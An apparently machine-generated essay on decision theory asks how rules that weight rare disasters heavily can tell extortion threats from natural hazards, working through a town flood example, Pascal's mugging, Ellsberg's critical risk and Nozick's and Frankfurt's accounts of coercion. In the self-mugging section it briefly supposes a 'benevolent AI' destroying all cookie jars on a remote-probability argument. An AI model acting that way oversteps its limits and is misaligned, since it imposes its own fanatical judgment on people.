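# Telling deliberate threats from natural hazards when an agent gives rare disasters heavy weight

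## What is a catastrophe-weighting rule, and why do threats cause trouble for it?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a town council, a company or a computer program, should choose when it doesn't know what its choices will lead to. Some of its rules, called catastrophe-weighting rules here, give heavy weight to rare disasters such as earthquakes, pandemics and reactor accidents, which are unlikely in any given year but would be terrible if they happened. Threats cause trouble for these rules because someone who wants money can claim that he will cause a terrible harm unless the agent pays, and the rules seem to require payment even when the claim is very doubtful.

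Here, a *hazard* is a possible harm whose probability doesn't depend on how anyone expects the agent to respond to it. Earthquakes and accidents are hazards. A *threat* is a harm that someone makes conditional on the agent's response in order to change that response. Philosophers disagree about exactly how to define a threat, but this definition is good enough for the arithmetic.

### Expected value and decision weights

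A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely something is, so a chance of 1 in 10,000 is 0.0001. The standard way to combine probabilities with stakes, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. The sum is the *expected value* of the choice. A ticket that pays $100 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of $25. No single ticket pays $25, but that is roughly the average payout over a great many tickets. Losses count as negative values, so a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1,000 has an expected value of minus $10.

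A rule multiplies a loss that has probability *p* by a *decision weight*, *w(p)*, which need not equal *p*. Under expected value, *w(p)* = *p*, so a loss that is twice as likely counts twice as much. People don't seem to choose this way. The behavioural-economics chapter *probability weighting* reports strong evidence that people overweight certainty relative to a 99% chance, which amounts to giving too much weight to the remaining 1%.

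Some philosophers think unequal weights can be rational as well as common. Lara Buchak, a philosopher at Princeton, has a theory in which an agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of its probability. One function she discusses, *r(p)* = *p*², can weight unlikely gains below their probability and unlikely losses above it. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a prize gets a weight of 1 in 100 million. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster, the agent starts from the disaster and has a 0.9999 chance of something better. Squaring 0.9999 gives 0.99980001, which leaves the disaster with a weight of 0.00019999, almost double its probability.

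Four simpler rules are enough to show the problem with threats.

- Expected value uses *w(p)* = *p* for every outcome, good or bad.
- Threshold discounting ignores every outcome whose probability falls below some small cutoff, and applies expected value to the rest. The research organisation behind Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* describes this as a common way to avoid being led around by tiny chances of enormous payoffs.
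- Asymmetric discounting applies the cutoff to gains only. Improbable prizes count for nothing, while improbable losses keep their full weight.
- Maximin compares the worst outcome that each option could lead to, and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Any chance above zero counts as much as certainty, so for the worst loss *w(p)* = 1.

A *catastrophe-weighting rule* gives improbable disasters at least their full expected weight, so *w(p)* is never less than *p* for a large loss. It may or may not discount improbable gains. Expected value just meets this standard, because it sets *w(p)* equal to *p*. Asymmetric discounting, maximin and Buchak's squared function also meet it. Threshold discounting doesn't, because it gives no weight to disasters whose probability is below the cutoff.

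That failure is the main practical complaint against thresholds. The French naturalist Buffon proposed one in 1777. He argued that a healthy man of 56 ignores the chance that he will die within the day. Mortality tables put the odds against it at 10,189 to 1, so Buffon concluded that a sensible person may disregard any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections. Every order of a shuffled deck of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, so a fixed cutoff would have the player ignore every order, though one of them is certain to turn up. It would also make little sense to ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million events. If those events are independent disasters, the chance that at least one happens is about 39%. Nicholas Smith, who defended a modern version of Buffon's idea in 2014, avoids this by letting the cutoff vary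 between decisions, but then someone has to choose the cutoff for a decision about flood defences.

There are also good reasons to weight disasters heavily. Some losses are so large that even a tiny chance of them matters. An asteroid more than ten kilometres wide strikes the Earth only about once in 150 million years, but it could end human civilisation. Expected value is attractive because luck averages out over time, but a town that has been destroyed has no later years in which that can happen. According to the summary of her interview on the podcast Mindscape, Buchak thinks it's rational to go to great lengths to avoid choices whose worst outcome is very bad. Finally, an agent that has time to consider only a small fraction of the possible outcomes should make sure that the extreme ones are among them, and the mathematical analysis in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making*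 supports overweighting them for that reason.

These considerations make asymmetric discounting look like a sensible compromise. An agent that follows it insures against fires and ignores lottery tickets, but the rule runs into trouble with threats.

### The flood and the letter

Suppose a town faces a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a flood that would cost it $1 billion. A barrier that would prevent the flood costs $50,000 a year. The expected loss without the barrier is 0.0001 × $1 billion, or $100,000 a year, so the barrier is worth twice its price.

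Then the council receives a letter from a man who threatens to flood the town this year unless it pays him $50,000. The council thinks he is almost certainly a crank. It puts the chance that he can and will carry out the threat at 1 in 10,000, and it assumes that he will leave the town alone if it pays. The expected loss from refusing is 0.0001 × $1 billion, or $100,000, which is twice what he demands.

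Most people, I suspect the council included, would build the barrier and throw the letter away.

 The rules don't separate the two cases:

| Rule | Build the barrier? | Pay the letter-writer? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold discounting, cutoff at Buffon's 1 in 10,000 | No | No |
| Threshold discounting, cutoff at 1 in a million | Yes | Yes |
| Asymmetric discounting | Yes | Yes |
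| Maximin | Yes | Yes |

Each of these rules depends only on the size and probability of the possible outcomes. The flood and the letter are the same in both respects, so no choice of *w* can make a rule treat them differently. If a council finds it absurd to pay and raises its cutoff until the letter drops out of the calculation, the flood drops out too, and the rule no longer supports building the barrier.

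These results assume that refusing to pay raises the chance of a flood by 1 in 10,000. If the council thought the writer just as likely to flood the town after being paid, paying would not reduce the risk, and every rule in the table would favor refusing. Maximin favors refusing if any chance of a flood remains after payment, because the worst case is then a flooded town that is also $50,000 poorer. The same is true of a flood barrier that might fail, so the two cases still get the same answer.

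Changing the weights causes problems even when nobody is making threats. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpleasant properties. It may be reckless, and recommend risking arbitrarily great gains at arbitrarily long odds for an enormous payoff. It may be timid, and recommend passing up arbitrarily great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Or it may deny that if A is better than B, and B better than C, then A is better than C. An agent that changes its weights so that it can ignore a threat must still accept at least one of these properties, and it still has no way to treat the threat differently from a natural hazard.

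### Pascal's mugging, as a threat and as a promise

The best-known version of the problem uses much larger numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, named it in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. The arrows are a notation for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger.

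The mugger's story is absurd, and its probability should shrink as the number of victims grows. But Yudkowsky argues that on one influential way of assigning probabilities, it doesn't shrink nearly fast enough. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of the preference for simple explanations, gives a hypothesis a lower probability the longer the shortest computer program that expresses it. A very short program can specify 3^^^^3, so adding an arrow lowers the probability of the mugger's story by only a modest factor while multiplying the stakes beyond comprehension. For an agent that does the sum literally, the tiny chance that the mugger is honest therefore outweighs everything else it cares about.

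Yudkowsky said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars. He worried about an AI that lacked whatever instinct makes people refuse. He wondered whether that instinct was a resistance to "arguments 'anyone could make'", and he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

Readers of the post raised two objections that bear on the town. One asked why refusing should make the deaths more likely, since it is just as easy to imagine a being who kills people when the mugger gets his money. Another reader answered that people keep their word more often than chance, which is enough to favor paying when the stakes are this large. The second objection was that an agent who takes such claims seriously lets anyone control it by asserting big enough numbers, and that the problem will only get worse "once word gets around".

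Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the case into a dialogue and replaced the threat with an offer. The mugger threatens to shoot Pascal but has forgotten his gun, so he proposes a deal instead. He claims to be a magician from the Seventh Dimension who can deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the man has these powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The ten livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. The expected gain is 100 happy days, minus the one Pascal gives up. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

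Expected value gives the same answer in both versions, and much of the philosophical discussion treats them together. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, uses "fanaticism" for the view that one should give up any finite amount for a tiny chance of a large enough gain, or to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough loss. The difference matters, however, for a catastrophe-weighting rule that discounts gains. Under asymmetric discounting, Pascal keeps his wallet, because the promised days are an improbable gain, but he pays Yudkowsky's mugger. Maximin gives the same two answers, provided that payment removes the danger. A swindler can therefore get money from such an agent by making a threat instead of a promise.

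Proposed solutions to the mugger's promise don't obviously carry over to the letter case. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that an agent can discount the mugger's reward if keeping its wallet might bring one of many equally good rewards that nobody has mentioned. This argument develops an idea similar to the first objection to Yudkowsky, and it is plausible when there is almost no evidence for the probabilities. In the letter case, though, the council's estimate of 1 in 10,000 already allows for the ways in which paying might make a flood more likely.

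Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* gives two cases much like the flood and the letter. In one, a shifty man promises, for some pocket change, to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord is withholding medicine from millions of children, and she promises to release it for the same pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days' time. Kaczmarek stipulates that the expected values are equal. He would walk away from the man and pay the warlord, because he thinks an agent may ignore far-fetched outcomes, meaning those that could happen only if its best understanding of the world were badly wrong. That description fits the spell working but not snow in Los Angeles.

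I don't think this helps the town, and Kaczmarek doesn't claim that it would.

 

Sabotaging a river's defences involves no magic, so the letter passes his test as easily as the flood does. In his own example, he would pay the person who is holding the medicine back. He also grants that the warlord could be lying, and that his principle only stops a mugger from making up for an implausible story with a larger reward.

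The letter isn't strictly a Pascal's mugging. According to the *Pascal's mugging* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the name applies to cases that combine very high stakes with very small probabilities, though people sometimes misapply it to anything with high stakes. A probability of 1 in 10,000 isn't small enough to qualify, since it is about the chance that Buffon's healthy man dies today. Threats therefore cause trouble at odds that safety engineers and insurers have to take seriously, where ignoring the threat is a much worse answer than it is for wizards.

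If the numbers really are the same, the council can't consistently build the barrier and ignore the letter under a rule that looks only at outcomes and their probabilities. It might argue that the numbers differ, because the town's answer to this letter affects the chance of receiving another but not the chance of heavy rain. Or it might accept the numbers and argue that a harm a person would cause calls for a different response.

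## How much can a threatener extract from an agent that weighs rare disasters heavily?

The council with the letter on its desk has two costs to compare. Paying costs the demand, *d*, for certain. Refusing leaves a probability *p* of the loss *L*, and the council's decision rule counts that prospect as *w(p)* × *L*. If paying would remove the danger completely, the rule tells the council to pay whenever

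*d* < *w(p)* × *L*.

The right-hand side is the *extraction price*, the most that an agent following the rule would pay to remove the threat. In the letter, *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *L* is $1 billion, so the extraction price under expected value is $100,000. The man asked for $50,000 but could have gotten almost $100,000.

The price depends heavily on the rule.

| Rule | Weight on a 1 in 10,000 loss | Extraction price of the letter |
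|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.0001 | $100,000 |
| Asymmetric discounting | 0.0001 | $100,000 |
| Buchak's squared function | 0.00019999 | $199,990 |
| A weight of ten times *p* | 0.001 | $1 million |
| Threshold discounting, cutoff at 1 in 1,000 | 0 | Nothing |
| Maximin | 1 | Anything under $1 billion |

Maximin is the most exploitable rule in the table. A council that followed it would pay $999 million to eliminate a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing $1 billion. With the threshold, the council would pay the threatener nothing, but it would also do nothing to guard against the flood.

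If paying only lowers the probability of a loss *L* from *p* to *q*, an agent that maximizes expected value will pay at most (*p* − *q*) × *L*. For example, if a town council puts the expected loss from a threatened flood at $100,000 and thinks paying would halve the flood's probability, the threatener can get at most $50,000.

### What the threatener controls

The same formula gives the most the council should pay each year for a perfect flood barrier. It works well for that purpose but causes trouble with the letter, because whoever wrote the letter can change the numbers that go into the formula.

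The letter-writer can first raise his demand. A contractor's price for the barrier depends on concrete, labour and what other contractors charge, but a letter-writer who can guess the council's estimates has no reason to stop at $50,000, since a demand of $99,000 would also succeed. In this respect, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. Both parties do better if the target pays than if the threatener carries out the threat, so they only have to settle the amount. The paper also draws attention to how much the target stands to lose and to threats that hurt the target much more than the threatener, both of which are relevant to a threat to flood a town.

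The threatener also chooses how large a loss to claim. Suppose he threatens the whole river basin and claims the damage will be $100 billion. If the council leaves the odds at 1 in 10,000, the extraction price rises a hundredfold, to $10 million. Hydrologists estimate the damage from a natural flood using maps and river records, and the council's worry about floods doesn't raise those estimates.

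The total also grows with the number of letters. A council that uses expected value would pay up to $1 million in response to ten letters from ten people, each as credible as the original, and letters take little effort to write. A commenter in *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, noted that a mugger who can get some amount from an agent can get twice as much by adjusting his numbers, or can come back and ask again. The commenter saw no obvious point at which this would stop, and listed a house, a year of slavery and a lifetime as a mind-controlled puppet among the things a mugger could demand.

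Paying letters can also take money from the protection the rule was meant to provide. Suppose the council has $400,000 a year for safety and funds whatever prevents the most expected loss per dollar. The barrier prevents $2 of expected loss per dollar. A letter that demands $40,000 to remove a $100,000 expected loss prevents $2.50 per dollar, so the council pays it first. Ten such letters use up the budget, leaving nothing for the barrier. The LessWrong commenter similarly worried that someone who pays every mugger may not have five dollars left for the one who can carry out his threat.

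The threatener also controls part of the evidence. He might enclose a photograph taken inside the control room of a sluice gate, which a real saboteur would be 20 times as likely to have as a crank. The council's estimate should then rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500, and the price under expected value to about $2 million. If the council instead ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000, the price jumps from nothing to about $2 million, so a threatener who knows the cutoff knows how much evidence he needs. His control is only partial because the council can still check the locks and call the police. A river also leaves evidence, such as old high-water marks, but nobody selects it to make the council pay.

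### Ellsberg's critical risk

Under expected value, the council pays when the probability *p* is greater than *d*/*L*. With a demand of $50,000 and a loss of $1 billion, it pays if it gives the letter's threat a probability above 1 in 20,000.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg analysed threats in a series of public lectures in Boston in March 1959. The opening lecture, which the RAND Corporation reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), sets up a game between a threatener and a victim. The victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can accept the result or punish.

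Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* retells one of Ellsberg's examples, which came from a newspaper. In December 1958, a grey-haired woman in a New York bank passed the teller a note. She wrote that she had acid in a glass and two men with her, and told him to put all his fives, tens and twenties in a bag. He could see a water glass of colourless liquid, and he gave her $3,420. She dropped the bag just outside, and when somebody picked it up and tried to return it, she ran away.

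Casselman assigns illustrative numbers to the teller's damage: 0 if he resists and she does nothing, 20 if he hands over the money, and 100 if he resists and she carries out the threat. If the chance of punishment is *p*, resisting has an expected damage of 100 × *p*, which equals the 20 for complying when *p* is 1/5. The teller should therefore hand over the money if he thinks the chance is above 1/5 and resist if he thinks it is lower. Ellsberg called this threshold the *critical risk*. When unpunished resistance causes no loss, the critical risk is the loss from complying divided by the loss from punishment, so the letter's critical risk is 1 in 20,000.

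The woman needed the teller to think there was at least a 20% chance she meant her threat. For the letter-writer, a 0.005% chance is enough, because his demand is tiny compared with the harm he threatens. He could lower that figure by asking for less or threatening more.

Ellsberg also applied the idea to nuclear strategy in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He defined the Soviet critical risk as the probability of an American strike at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking and waiting. He thought a low critical risk was dangerous because the ambiguous signals that warning systems sometimes produce could then make a Soviet attack look rational. He proposed raising it by making American retaliatory forces less vulnerable, for example by putting missiles on submarines. The town could raise its own critical risk in a roughly similar way. If an embankment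 around the town centre cut the loss from $1 billion to $100 million, the critical risk for a $50,000 demand would rise to 1 in 2,000. The embankment would also help in a natural flood.

Heavy weighting has the opposite effect. The council now pays when *w(p)* is greater than *d*/*L*. If *w(p)* is ten times *p*, a 1 in 200,000 chance that the writer is serious is enough, and in Casselman's version of the bank case the teller should pay at a probability of 2%. Under maximin, any chance above zero is enough.

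Ellsberg noted that most threats start out implausible, because carrying one out usually harms the threatener or is irrational for him. He may face a long prison sentence and get no money. Ellsberg described four ways to overcome this problem. A threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, make the victim unsure of what would be rational, or appear to be irrational (or, as with Hitler, actually be irrational). All of these take effort or carry risk. A threatener needs much less of this against an agent that multiplies small probabilities by ten, so people who could never have frightened an expected-value agent can make a living by threatening this one.

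### Do larger claims deserve less belief?

One natural reply is that the council should lower the odds below 1 in 10,000 as the claimed damage goes up, because flooding a whole river basin is harder than flooding one town, and a liar can easily exaggerate. If the probability falls in proportion to the claimed damage, the $100 billion threat gets a probability of 1 in 1 million, and the extraction price stays at $100,000.

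A reader of Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* argued that the numbers are suspect because even someone who really could kill a vast number of people would do better to exaggerate by a factor of ten and ask for $10 instead of $5, so a figure that nobody can check carries no information. Another reader replied that a liar doesn't need to exaggerate by a factor of ten when he can make up any number.

Yudkowsky returned to the problem in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), which discusses a more principled version of the reply, based on a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson. When one person's choice settles the fate of a million others, very few people can be the one who chooses, so an agent should start out thinking it about a million times less likely that it is that person. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. It cancels the size of the claim, so the weight the agent gives the mugger's demand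 depends only on the strength of his evidence. If he shows the agent evidence that is a thousand times more likely if his story is true than if it is false, his demand matters a thousand times more, whether he claims to hold a million lives or far more.

When the numbers are very large, the penalty can make an agent dismiss evidence it should accept. In Yudkowsky's story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives. A googolplex is 1 followed by a googol of zeros, and a googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros. The target gives the mugger's claim a prior probability of one in a googolplex and refuses. He still refuses after the mugger tears open the sky, because no experience a human brain could have would be strong enough evidence. Later a colleague brings him simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. He rejects those too, because they imply that humanity's descendants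 could number a googolplex.

Yudkowsky thinks a more careful version does better. If the hundred billion humans who have ever lived are responsible for 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life, he puts the prior probability of being in their position at around 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence would overcome that prior, and human eyes take in far more than that every second. He finds the resulting state of mind odd but says he sees no better candidate than a leverage penalty combined with a complexity penalty.

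For the town, proportional disbelief stops the writer from raising the price by adding zeros to the threatened loss, at least under expected value. The writer can still demand the original $100,000, and someone else can send a second letter. Proportional disbelief can also fail to cap the price for agents that weight small probabilities heavily. Suppose the decision weight is the square root of the probability. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 billion then has a weight of 1 in 100 and a price of $10 million. A 1 in 1 million chance of losing $100 billion has a weight of 1 in 1,000 and a price of $100 million. The price rises tenfold even though the council's belief falls a hundredfold. Proportional disbelief caps the price only if the decision weight falls at least as fast as the probability.

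A blunter response is to be almost certain that the mugger is lying. The EA Forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends this as the most promising way to justify refusing him, because Beckstead and Thomas showed that the alternatives are unattractive. It also concedes that an agent with this attitude could still take some long-shot gambles. Near-certainty may be reasonable when the mugger claims to be a wizard, but it is hard to justify for the letter, because people do commit sabotage and the council has already allowed for the likelihood that this man is a crank.

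Capping the value of outcomes is another standard answer to the mugger. If no loss can be worse than some maximum *M*, the price can never exceed *w(p)* × *M*. A town already has such a cap, since it can't lose more than everything it has. If that were $5 billion, a town using expected value would pay up to $500,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 threat of losing it all. The cap rules out absurd claims but would still allow a demand of $50,000.

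### Can an agent mug itself?

In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter called Kindly questioned the assumption, made so far in this section, that the mugger is the source of the problem. Kindly said that if you are vulnerable to the mugging, you "can mug yourself just fine without my help." Readers of the thread could already assign some probability, however small, to Kindly torturing an enormous number of people, and a few familiar, easily written sentences would hardly change it.

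Another participant objected that the change needn't be large. With enough victims, a shift of one in a googolplex would decide what the agent should do. Kindly answered that this holds only if the agent's other probabilities already balance to within one in a googolplex, which they surely don't. Some other remote possibility would already have determined the agent's choice before the mugger spoke.

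A third commenter gave the example of a god who will torture people forever if they steal from cookie jars. The existence of monotheistic religions is weak evidence for such a god, so perhaps a powerful and benevolent AI ought to destroy all cookie jars. The commenter didn't expect this particular idea to win out, but thought some equally ridiculous one would.

*Pascal's Muggle* explains that an expected value can fail to settle on any number when the stakes grow faster than the probabilities shrink. If each hypothesis on a list is half as probable as the one before but has three times the stakes, each contributes 1.5 times as much as the last, and the total grows without limit. This can happen without a threat. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* comes close to this without magic. In it, a stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, arguing from plausible facts about the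 long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it.

The commenter with the cookie jar argued that people refuse the mugger because humans evolved to resist cheats. If that is the only reason to refuse him, an agent that acts on remote possibilities when nobody is asking for money should also pay the mugger, and threats would deserve no special treatment.

A better reason for refusing came from the commenter who had worried about becoming a puppet. That person would give five dollars towards a system for deflecting a meteor but would refuse a mugger at the same odds, because paying muggers lets many people extract value repeatedly. The argument looked weaker when another participant asked for a calculation. Being robbed repeatedly, or even being tricked into launching nuclear missiles, is a finite loss that 3^^^^3 deaths can outweigh at any probability the agent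 is likely to assign. The commenter also admitted that a threat unlikely to be followed by others would probably succeed.

The argument from exploitation is much stronger at the scale of the town. The council's list of hazards is long but finite, and the expected losses add up to a definite total. If the council finds 100 separate risks, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and a $50,000 barrier against each, it should spend $5 million a year and can expect to prevent $10 million in losses. This spending is not self-mugging, because nobody invented the dangers to collect the money.

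Telling threats from hazards could therefore solve the exploitation problem. If the council recognised threats and refused to pay anything for them, the writer would gain nothing by adding zeros, recruiting friends or enclosing photographs, and the council could weight floods as heavily as it liked. But ten refused letters would still leave the town with an expected loss of $1 million, the most that an expected-value council would have paid to be rid of them. Under that rule, refusing is worthwhile only if it also reduces the number of threats.

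Distinguishing threats from natural hazards doesn't help with improbable stakes that involve no threatener. An agent that believes the dark-energy equations still has to decide how much to sacrifice for a tiny increase in the chance that a googolplex of people will exist, and there is no demand for it to refuse. It needs a cap on value, a cutoff or some other limit, with the drawbacks that Beckstead and Thomas identified. The stranger in the pub is harder to classify. He wants something from Pascal, as a mugger does, but he has no power over the future he describes, and his mentioning it doesn't change how dangerous it is.

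## What makes a proposal a threat rather than an offer or a warning?

To ignore the letter and still pay for a flood barrier, the council has to be able to recognise a threat. The working definition of a threat covers the letter, but it also seems to cover a lot of ordinary business. A bank will repossess a house if the borrower stops paying, and an employer will fire a worker who never turns up. Both make a harm conditional on what someone does, partly to influence that person. An agent that refused to go along with any proposal of this form would soon lose its house and its job.

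Philosophers have mostly approached this question through the idea of coercion, the use of force or threats to control what someone does. Kiener's article *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual short definitions. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a *baseline*, the situation against which "worse off" and "better off" are measured. Philosophers have disagreed about how to choose it since Robert Nozick raised the problem in 1969.

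### Worse off than what?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* uses a formula to show why threats are hard to tell from offers. A typical threat has the form "P will bring about C if and only if Q does A", where P makes the proposal, Q receives it, and C is something Q doesn't want. An ordinary sale has the same form, since a travel agent will withhold a holiday if and only if the customer doesn't pay. Even the same words, "Your money or your life", could come from a robber or from a company that sells a life-saving drug.

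A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline, and an offer if it is not. The robber's victim would rather hand over her valuables than get hurt. People normally keep their valuables without getting hurt, so the robber has made a threat. The travel agent's customer would rather pay than go without the holiday, but going without is no worse than the baseline, since people don't normally get free holidays, so the agent has made an offer. Some proposals, which philosophers call "throffers", would leave the recipient better off than the baseline if she complies and worse off if she refuses. This method counts them as threats.

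The same method separates the letter from the flood barrier. The contractor who would build the barrier and the letter-writer both want $50,000.

| Proposal | Expected cost if the council pays | Expected cost if it refuses | Expected cost with no proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor will build a barrier | $50,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| The letter-writer will flood the town | $50,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

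The letter-writer's row leaves out natural floods because the council's response to him doesn't change their odds. The rules described earlier use only the two middle columns, where the rows are identical. The rows differ in the last column. If the council turns the contractor down, the town is as well off as it would have been without him, but if it turns the letter-writer down, the town is $100,000 worse off in expectation than if he had never written.

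"No proposal" is only one candidate for the last column, and it gives strange answers in other cases. Much of the argument since 1969 has been about what to put there instead.

### Nozick's two baselines

Nozick's essay, also called "Coercion", lists conditions under which one person coerces another. Roughly, P coerces Q into not doing something when P, who wants to stop Q, credibly says he will bring about a consequence that makes the act less attractive, and Q holds back partly to avoid that consequence. On this definition, P hasn't coerced Q unless Q gives in, and most later writers agree. This condition matters little to the council, because a letter it throws away is still a threat.

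Nozick's baseline is the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that these words are ambiguous. "Expected" can mean either predicted or required. A teacher can require her pupils to hand in their homework on Monday without predicting that they will. Nozick recognized that the two meanings can give different baselines.

In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning for reasons unrelated to the slave's behavior. One day the owner says he will skip the next day's beating if and only if the slave now performs some task. This is an offer relative to what would normally happen, because the slave can avoid a beating he would otherwise get, but a threat relative to what morality requires, because nobody should be beating or owning him. Nozick thought it was a threat.

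In his contrasting example, a drug dealer who regularly sells an addict a dose for $20 announces that, from now on, the addict must also beat someone up. Morality doesn't require anyone to supply the drugs, so by that standard the addict loses nothing he was owed. But he is worse off than under the usual sale, and Nozick counted the proposal as a threat. If someone who had never supplied the addict proposed the same exchange, it would be an offer.

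Nozick proposed that when the baselines disagree, we should use the course of events that the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the moral baseline applies to him. The addict would rather keep buying drugs for $20, so the predictive baseline applies to him.

The preference rule gets both cases right, but it seems designed to fit them. The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the two baselines differ, and he proposed letting them decide every case. But people can prefer almost anything. A worker would like his salary without working, and a customer would like free electricity. Relative to those preferences, an employer who pays only for work and a power company that charges for electricity are making threats. Gorr limited which preferences count, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his limits don't rule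 out cases like these.

The council needn't worry about any of this in the case of the letter. Nobody normally floods the town, and nobody should.

### When a statement about harm is only a warning

Nozick's distinction between threats and warnings is more useful to the council than his baselines are. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, illustrates his conditions with an example. A man shouts, "One more step, and you are dead!", meaning that he will shoot. His hearer sees a rock hanging dangerously overhead, takes the shout as a friendly warning about it, and stands still. The gunman tried to coerce him and got what he wanted, but the hearer stopped only to avoid the rock. Nozick therefore counted a case as coercion only if the hearer knew he had been threatened.

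If the shout had come from a passer-by who had noticed the rock, there would have been no threat to know about. The passer-by isn't going to make the rock fall. A harder case arises when the speaker would cause the harm himself. Nozick's example was an employer who tells his workers that he will close the business if they vote for a union. The handout separates four versions:

- The employer would rather stay open, but he commits himself to closing so that the workers will vote no. This is a threat.
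- He doesn't care whether he stays open, and he announces the closure to influence the vote. This is also a threat.
- He would really rather close than deal with a union. He says so truthfully, and he says it because he hopes to influence the vote. Nozick leaned towards calling this a warning, but others dispute it.
- He would rather close, and he tells the workers only so that they know. This is a warning.

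On Nozick's view, whether the employer is making a threat depends on why he has decided to close, not on why he announces it. In the disputed version, he would close anyway, so he hasn't tied the closure to the vote in order to make voting yes unattractive. Similarly, when a teacher tells a lazy student that he is going to fail, she says it to make him work, but she will fail him because his work is bad, not to punish laziness.

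Someone can make a threat without wanting the other person to comply. In the handout's example, a gunman demands money after betting a friend that the victim will refuse. He hopes the victim refuses, and he intends to shoot if that happens. This is clearly a threat, because he has made refusal worse than it was, and doing so was part of his reason for deciding to shoot.

The stranger in the pub who wanted a pint for the sake of the far future hasn't arranged for that future to go badly if he doesn't get the pint, so his claim is a kind of warning, and probably a bad one. A flood barrier salesman who shows the council a flood map is also giving a warning, with better evidence. Describing a danger in order to profit from it isn't in itself a threat.

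The employer's case is hard to classify in practice because the workers hear the same sentence in the first and third versions. To tell which one they are hearing, they would need to know what he would do if he had no hope of changing their votes. He has good reason to mislead them, since a threat is more likely to work if they take it for a warning. Even workers determined to defy threats will take account of a fact about what will happen.

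### What if the harm is what usually happens?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected to Nozick's predictive baseline with the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they would have been in the normal course of events, but he has only made them a poorer offer. In the handout's version, a shop that has sold bread for 10 Turkish lira for a year sharply raises the price, which may be unfair but surely isn't a threat.

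The mistake would be expensive for the town. Suppose the contractor has been charging $50,000 a year and now wants $60,000. If the baseline is the usual course of events, in which the town has its barrier for $50,000, then losing the barrier leaves the town $50,000 worse off than the baseline, and the contractor is making a threat. A council that refused all threats would cancel the contract, saving $60,000 a year but taking on an expected loss of $100,000.

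The opposite mistake, treating a threat as an offer, is worse. Suppose a gang has wrecked the town's sluice gates every spring for five years, doing $200,000 of damage each time. This year it proposes to leave them alone for $50,000. Based on that record, the town should expect to lose $200,000, so under a predictive baseline the proposal counts as a generous offer, just as the slave owner's does. Any threatener who can do some damage first can shift the baseline this way, and a council that refuses threats but accepts good offers will pay him. This makes a predictive baseline risky for an agent that others are trying to exploit.

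*Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), another handout from the same course, describes Frankfurt's alternative, a "subtraction baseline". It compares the proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened, rather than with what usually happens. The contractor who raises the price to $60,000 is still making an offer, because without the contractor there would be no barrier at any price. The gang is making a threat, because there would be no damage if it weren't there.

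This is a clear improvement, but the result depends on how much of the proposer's behaviour the council subtracts. If it removes only this year's proposal, the gang still wrecks the gates as usual, and its demand counts as an offer again. If it removes the gang altogether, it gets the right answer here, but the same method misclassifies innocent people. A neighbour who plays the drums every evening for pleasure would count as a threatener if he agreed to stop for $10, because the street would have been quiet without him.

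Subtraction also seems too lenient toward people who withhold help. Suppose a man is drowning, and a passer-by will pull him out for $10,000. The man would die if the passer-by weren't there, so subtraction classes the proposal as an offer. Frankfurt added that refusing to help can amount to a threat when the proposer has the other person "in his power". For that, the recipient must have no other ready source of help, he must need the help badly, and the proposer must ask an unfair or improper price. Frankfurt illustrated the first two conditions with a victim who owns magic seven-league boots. A robber who demands his money or his life has no power over him, because he can use the boots to leave.

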